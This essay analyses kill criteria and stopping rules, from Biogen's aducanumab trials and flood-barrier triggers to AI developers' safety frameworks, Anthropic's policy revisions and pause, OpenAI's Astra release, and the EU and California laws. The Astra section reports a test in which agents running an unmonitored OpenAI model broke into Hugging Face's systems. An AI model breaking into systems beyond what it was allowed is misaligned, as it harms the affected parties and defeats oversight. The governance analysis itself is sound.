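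Biogen may have been wrong to stop the trials and the FDA wrong to approve the drug. The first judgement seems fairly secure, because the interim data contradicted an assumption the rule depended on. The second is more contested, but one promising trial and one failed trial made a poor case for approval, and most of the researchers Alzforum asked wanted more data first. A related drug, lecanemab, later won full approval, which makes it more plausible that aducanumab had some effect but does not prove it.

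Stopping early also kept the trials from collecting much of the evidence that could have shown whether the drug worked. Almost half the patients had no 78-week result. If the trials had run to the end, Biogen might have had a convincing success or a clear failure, and either would have been more useful than the incomplete results it got.

### Projects whose goals change

Biogen knew what it was trying to show, but some projects change their purpose as they go, which makes it much harder to define failure in advance. This is one form of deep uncertainty, where people cannot agree on the possible outcomes or their probabilities.

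Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal (2004) discuss this problem in *What Is Not a Real Option*. Managers often describe an exploratory project as an option, a small stake that gives the firm the right to invest more later. As the worked example showed, such a stake is worth more than a full commitment only if the firm will drop the project when the news is bad. The holder of a financial option can easily tell when to let it lapse, by comparing the market price with the price in the contract, and normally cannot influence either price.

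A firm's project is different because the firm can change it in response to bad news. If a new material proves too weak for aircraft, the team can try it in tennis rackets, and if the rackets don't sell, it can try medical implants. Each failure shows only that the material has not yet succeeded in a particular use. Adner and Levinthal conclude that firms must either fix a project's goals in advance, which makes it possible to abandon the project but rules out unexpected discoveries, or leave the goals open and lose any clear point at which to stop.

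In *Real Options as Engines of Choice and Heterogeneity*, Rita McGrath, Walter Ferrier and Aubrey Mendelow (2004) replied that Adner and Levinthal had drawn the boundaries of options reasoning too narrowly. They argued that such investments are valuable partly because they can lead to uses that nobody had planned. They saw a firm's inability to abandon projects as a management problem that it can work on, rather than proof that options reasoning is unsuitable.

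Both sides have a point, but the reply does little to solve the practical problem that even the team may be unable to tell, at the time, whether a change of direction is a discovery or an excuse. A firm can reduce the problem by treating each new goal as a new project, which has to compete for money and needs its own kill criterion. The firm could then move from aircraft to tennis rackets, but the money already spent on aircraft would not count in the racket project's favor. Some good ideas will lose the competition because they are too new for anyone to defend with figures.

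### False alarms and late warnings

Planners who prepare for climate change face another kind of deep uncertainty. They know what they want to prevent, but not how fast the sea will rise or how rainfall will change. Many therefore plan a sequence of measures and move to the next one when something they monitor passes a trigger value. *Assessing the Capacity of Adaptive Policy Pathways to Adapt on Time by Mapping Trigger Values to Their Outcomes* (Luciano Raso, Jan Kwakkel and Jos Timmermans, 2019) treats the choice of that value as a trade-off between acting unnecessarily and acting too late.

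An invented example shows how hard the choice can be. A town will need a $100 million flood barrier only if the sea is rising fast. Measurements vary from year to year, so any trigger will sometimes be wrong. A false alarm wastes the $100 million, and a late warning causes $500 million of extra damage. The last two columns give the expected cost of these errors under different beliefs about how fast the sea is rising.

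| Trigger (measured rise per year) | False alarm if the rise is slow | Late warning if the rise is fast | Cost if a fast rise has a 50% chance | Cost if a fast rise has a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mm | 30% | 5% | $27.5m | $29.8m |
| 6 mm | 15% | 15% | $45m | $18m |
| 7 mm | 5% | 30% | $77.5m | $12.3m |

Someone who gives a fast rise an even chance should choose the lowest trigger, while someone who gives it a one in 20 chance should choose the highest. Better arithmetic won't settle their disagreement, because they start from different probabilities. Under deep uncertainty, the planners may have no agreed way to choose between those probabilities.

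A kill criterion can raise a false alarm and stop a project that should continue, or it can miss a project that should stop. Making the criterion stricter reduces one error and increases the other. More accurate measurement can reduce both, but it takes time and money, and a project may get worse while its managers wait.

### Reviewing instead of stopping

One remedy is to have the kill criterion trigger a review instead of a stop. Gallo and Roychoudhury recommend this for clinical trials, and would treat futility thresholds as "flags". Reviewers would ask whether later patients differ from earlier ones, whether other measures look more promising and whether the drug seems to help some groups more than others. If the answers are unclear, the trial can continue to a second check rather than to its planned end.

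They still want developers to use futility rules. If a drug clearly isn't going to work, it is hard to justify asking patients to keep taking it and accepting its risks. A developer may also be more willing to start a long and expensive trial if it can stop partway.

Treating a threshold as a flag for review doesn't help if the reviewers still follow the number. In the aducanumab case, the threshold allowed Biogen to stop but did not require it to, and the independent committee had seen the conflicting results when it recommended stopping.

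The more common danger is that reviewers are too lenient, as the few terminations under the Nunn-McCurdy Act suggest. Suppose 100 projects meet their kill criterion. If they continued, 20 would gain $30 million each and the other 80 would lose $10 million each. Stopping them all forgoes $600 million in gains but avoids $800 million in losses. A strict reviewer who saves 15 good projects and lets 20 bad ones through does $250 million better than stopping them all. A lenient reviewer who saves all 20 good projects but lets 70 bad ones through does $100 million worse. So reviewers can make some mistakes and still do better than an automatic stop, but they have to refuse many projects.

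That is more likely if the reviewer has no stake in the project. The people who set the criterion can also write down its assumptions, so that the reviewer has something definite to check. In Biogen's case, one line limiting the rule to cases where the two trials gave similar results might have been enough. The reviewer can also grant a fixed amount of time or money, after which the project stops unless it meets a second condition.

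Continuing past a kill criterion shouldn't make it easier to succeed, either. When statisticians let a trial continue past a futility threshold, they keep the same standard of proof for the final result. Aducanumab was given an easier test. The evidence that it slowed patients' decline failed to persuade the FDA's advisers, and the agency then approved it for clearing plaque.

Whether a review is worth these complications depends on which mistake people can undo. A company can rarely restart a clinical trial once it has told the patients and doctors that the drug seems not to work, so a review before stopping is very valuable. Climbers who turn back on Everest can return another year, as Doug Hansen did, but those who carry on too late may die. A review at two in the afternoon would also leave the decision to tired people who are short of oxygen and can see the summit.

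## Would AI developers' stated stopping conditions bind in practice?

At Anthropic and OpenAI, stated stopping conditions have led to stricter safeguards and partial pauses. But the companies have decided for themselves what the conditions required, and Anthropic has dropped its promise to pause.

### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. For each ability, the developer sets a capability threshold, the level at which it must strengthen its safeguards or halt. For example, it might promise not to release a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon until it can reliably block requests for that help. A pause commitment is a promise to stop training or releasing a model if the safeguards aren't ready.

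Unlike Duke's formula, this usually sets no date, and it lets the developer avoid stopping by building the safeguards in time, which is the desired outcome. A framework that has never caused a pause may therefore be working well. The hard case is when a model reaches a threshold before the safeguards are ready. The developer then judges both the model and the safeguards, much as the Pentagon certifies its own weapons programmes.

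Three decisions show how AI developers' stated stopping conditions have worked in practice. Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards for its Claude models in May 2025, OpenAI released its Astra model in September 2026, and Anthropic delayed training its next model in November 2026.

| | Anthropic, May 2025 | OpenAI, August to September 2026 | Anthropic, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the model reach a threshold? | Uncertain | Yes | No threshold reported |
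| Did the developer say so? | It said it could not rule it out | Yes | Not applicable |
| Did it stop? | No, it added safeguards | In part | It delayed training |
| Did the text change? | Yes, eight days earlier | OpenAI announced a rewrite during the episode | Anthropic had removed its pause commitment in February |

### Anthropic's pause commitment

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever its ability to build more powerful models outpaced its ability to make them safe. An escape clause allowed it to set these commitments aside, at first only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that it threatened imminent catastrophe. Anthropic said it would consult governments before using the clause.

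In October 2024 Anthropic widened the clause to let it lower its required safeguards if any other developer put the world at serious risk by passing a threshold, or being about to pass one, without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the danger would then be small.

That reasoning has a weakness when several companies use it. Suppose five developers together create a 10% chance of catastrophe, and if just one stopped, the chance would fall only to 9%. Each can truthfully say that its own contribution is small, but if all five carry on for that reason, the risk stays at 10%.

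On 14 May 2025 Anthropic issued version 2.2, which narrowed the security standard for its next level of safeguards. The standard no longer required protection against theft by certain insiders, including employees with access to the systems that handle a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Eight days later Anthropic applied that level of safeguards for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. The change may have been reasonable, since it is very hard to stop a thief who already has legitimate access. But the timing resembles the Pentagon's rebaselining, and it is unclear whether Anthropic could have met the old standard without a delay.

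Anthropic applied the safeguards to Opus 4 because it couldn't show that the model was below the threshold, though it hadn't established that the model had crossed it. This was a cautious way to handle an unclear result, and Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed it to develop better filters for dangerous requests.

Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, removed the pause commitment. Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention the removal, but it gives three reasons for restructuring the policy:

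- Test results were more ambiguous than the company had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before they finished.
- Governments had been slow to act, and the political mood had turned towards competitiveness and growth.
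- One company might be unable to provide the safeguards needed at the highest levels. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who defended the revision, also argued that rivals would not stop if Anthropic did, and that a strict pause rule gives a company a reason not to declare that a model has crossed a threshold. The loan covenants described earlier give some support to the second argument, since borrowers seem to avoid breaching at least some of the limits.

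These reasons aren't equally good. Anthropic had already dealt with ambiguous results in May 2025 by acting as if the model had crossed the threshold. The lack of adequate safeguards is an odd reason for dropping a pause commitment, because that is the situation the commitment was meant for. The case for dropping it therefore depends mostly on the argument about rivals. If a pause by one company would only let a less careful one take the lead, keeping the promise could make the world less safe. But competition was already foreseeable in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise.

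Critics reply that a promise its author can amend at will is no commitment, and they are nearly right. Anthropic did have to abandon the old text publicly and explain itself, but the text couldn't make Anthropic pause once the company had decided that pausing was a mistake.

GovAI, a research institute that studies AI governance, gave the revision a mixed verdict. On the positive side, Anthropic must now publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, including any gap between its own safeguards and those it thinks the whole industry needs, and outside experts must review the report in some cases. However, the company's safety targets are now "nonbinding but publicly-declared". *Time* magazine reported that the new policy still promises a delay if Anthropic's leaders believe both that the company is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant, so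 Anthropic itself decides whether the conditions are met.

### OpenAI's Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before release for a model that reaches a "High" threshold, and during development as well for one that reaches a "Critical" threshold. A model can count as Critical in cybersecurity by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI promised in that case to "halt further development" until it had "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard".

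OpenAI hadn't yet written that standard. The framework gave examples of safeguards only for models rated High, and the company expected to update it before any model was rated Critical. Anthropic had left its highest levels largely undefined. Both companies had written a stopping condition but put off deciding what would allow them to start again.

OpenAI then had to decide quickly:

- On 7 August 2026, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet new security controls.
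- On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for its latest models intended for release. The largest planned training run was still on hold, as was a "significant number" of other tasks involving Astra.
- On 28 August OpenAI restarted the large run.
- On 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release.
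- On 3 September it released the model, as OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirms.

OpenAI didn't report a complete halt at any point. The closest thing to one was the two-week pause, which the company links to a separate event, a test in which agents running another unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the company had not been monitoring that model because it had underestimated what the model could do. The finding about Astra led OpenAI to pause only the work that didn't meet its new controls.

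Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on how one reads the framework. On a plain reading, it should have stopped developing Astra until it had a standard for Critical models. OpenAI could answer that it specified the necessary controls at once, so it no longer had a reason to halt. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the framework as requiring "safeguards even for internal deployment". The framework does require them, but a company can put them in place while continuing development. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) similarly reported that OpenAI would "slow down" development.

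The more generous reading is possible, but it leaves the condition with little force of its own. OpenAI chose the controls, judged them sufficient and released the model, all within 27 days of its first announcement. Under the framework, the chief executive, or someone they name, makes the final decision. An internal advisory group makes recommendations but can't block a release. The board can reverse the decision.

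OpenAI also announced during the episode that it would revise the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was under way by 18 August. But OpenAI's definition of the Critical threshold on 1 September was the same as in April 2025, and the company declared that Astra met it.

The framework also has an escape clause, which lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if it can confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. OpenAI justified releasing Astra by the quality of its own safeguards, not by a rival's actions.

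OpenAI first released Astra only to selected organisations and promised it to paying ChatGPT users and outside software developers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). It initially restricted the most advanced cybersecurity uses to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that OpenAI accepted this would also delay some legitimate security work.

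Astra is evidence against the strongest form of Karnofsky's worry, since a company whose framework called for a halt still declared that its model had crossed the line. But the declaration set the company back fairly little. Although OpenAI described "great cost and delays" to its research and estimated that its new monitoring used roughly a fifth as much computing as the work being monitored, it could still release the model within a month. A company facing a year's halt might not conclude from the same test results that its model had crossed the line.

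### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended) and to protect its weights from theft, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Nobody reported that a preset condition had triggered it.

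Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety-related projects.

This is some evidence that discretion can serve the same purpose as a kill criterion. Anthropic acted before anything had gone wrong, and it didn't have to wait for an ambiguous test to produce a clear result. That is an advantage when a company may have good reason to worry but no agreed measure of the danger.

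The delay is weaker evidence about what Anthropic would do under more pressure. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had simply finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a whistleblower would probably expose a fake pause. A third, Roger Dearnaley, supported the decision but suggested it had become easier because OpenAI had slowed down by a similar amount and Chinese developers were falling behind. If so, the delay was a smaller sacrifice than Amodei's account implies.

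The condition for extending the delay is also loose. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks*, reports that Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. The condition sets a date but no state that outsiders could check. If training starts in January, they will find it hard to tell whether Anthropic finished the work or lowered its standard.

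*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay announcing the delay, rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. Amodei believes it is possible to build AI safely, and writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is also a stopping condition, but outsiders can find out whether it has been met only by asking Anthropic. However, the company has begun working with independent evaluators who have access similar to an employee's and may be able to tell whether a pause is real. Amodei also wants legislation to limit the pace of AI development, which suggests that he doesn't think voluntary restraint is enough.

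### What the law adds

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks. A Code of Practice published in July 2025 offers them a voluntary way to show that they comply, and Anthropic and OpenAI have signed it. Signatories agree to go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if they determine that its risks are acceptable. Otherwise, they must reduce the risks first, and may have to withhold or withdraw the model.

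This is closer to a true stopping rule than most of the companies' own rules, because it applies whatever their rivals do. But each company defines "acceptable" in its own framework, and it can revise that framework as long as it sends the new version to the EU's AI Office within five business days. Unlike with the companies' own rules, a regulator can challenge the company's judgement. From August 2026, the act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

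California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and forbids materially false or misleading statements about whether they are doing so. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the cost of holding back a leading model.

SB 53 still allows a company to amend its framework, but the company must publish any material change and its reasons within 30 days. The Astra episode took less than 30 days from the first announcement to the release. A developer could in principle loosen its framework, release a model and only then publish the change.

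The law also may not apply to a developer's best-known safety document. Anthropic says it meets such legal requirements through documents including a Frontier Compliance Framework, which is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. It may therefore be able to weaken the policy without changing its legal obligations. And because the law holds developers to what they have written, it gives them a reason to write vaguer promises.

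An early dispute over SB 53 shows how much can depend on a framework's wording. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI had treated the model as High in cybersecurity. For that level, the framework lists safeguards against a misbehaving model among the requirements to be met before large-scale internal use. OpenAI replied that these safeguards applied only if the model could also act by itself over long periods, and that it was complying with the law. The framework mentions that ability in its description of the risk, but not in the list of requirements next to it.
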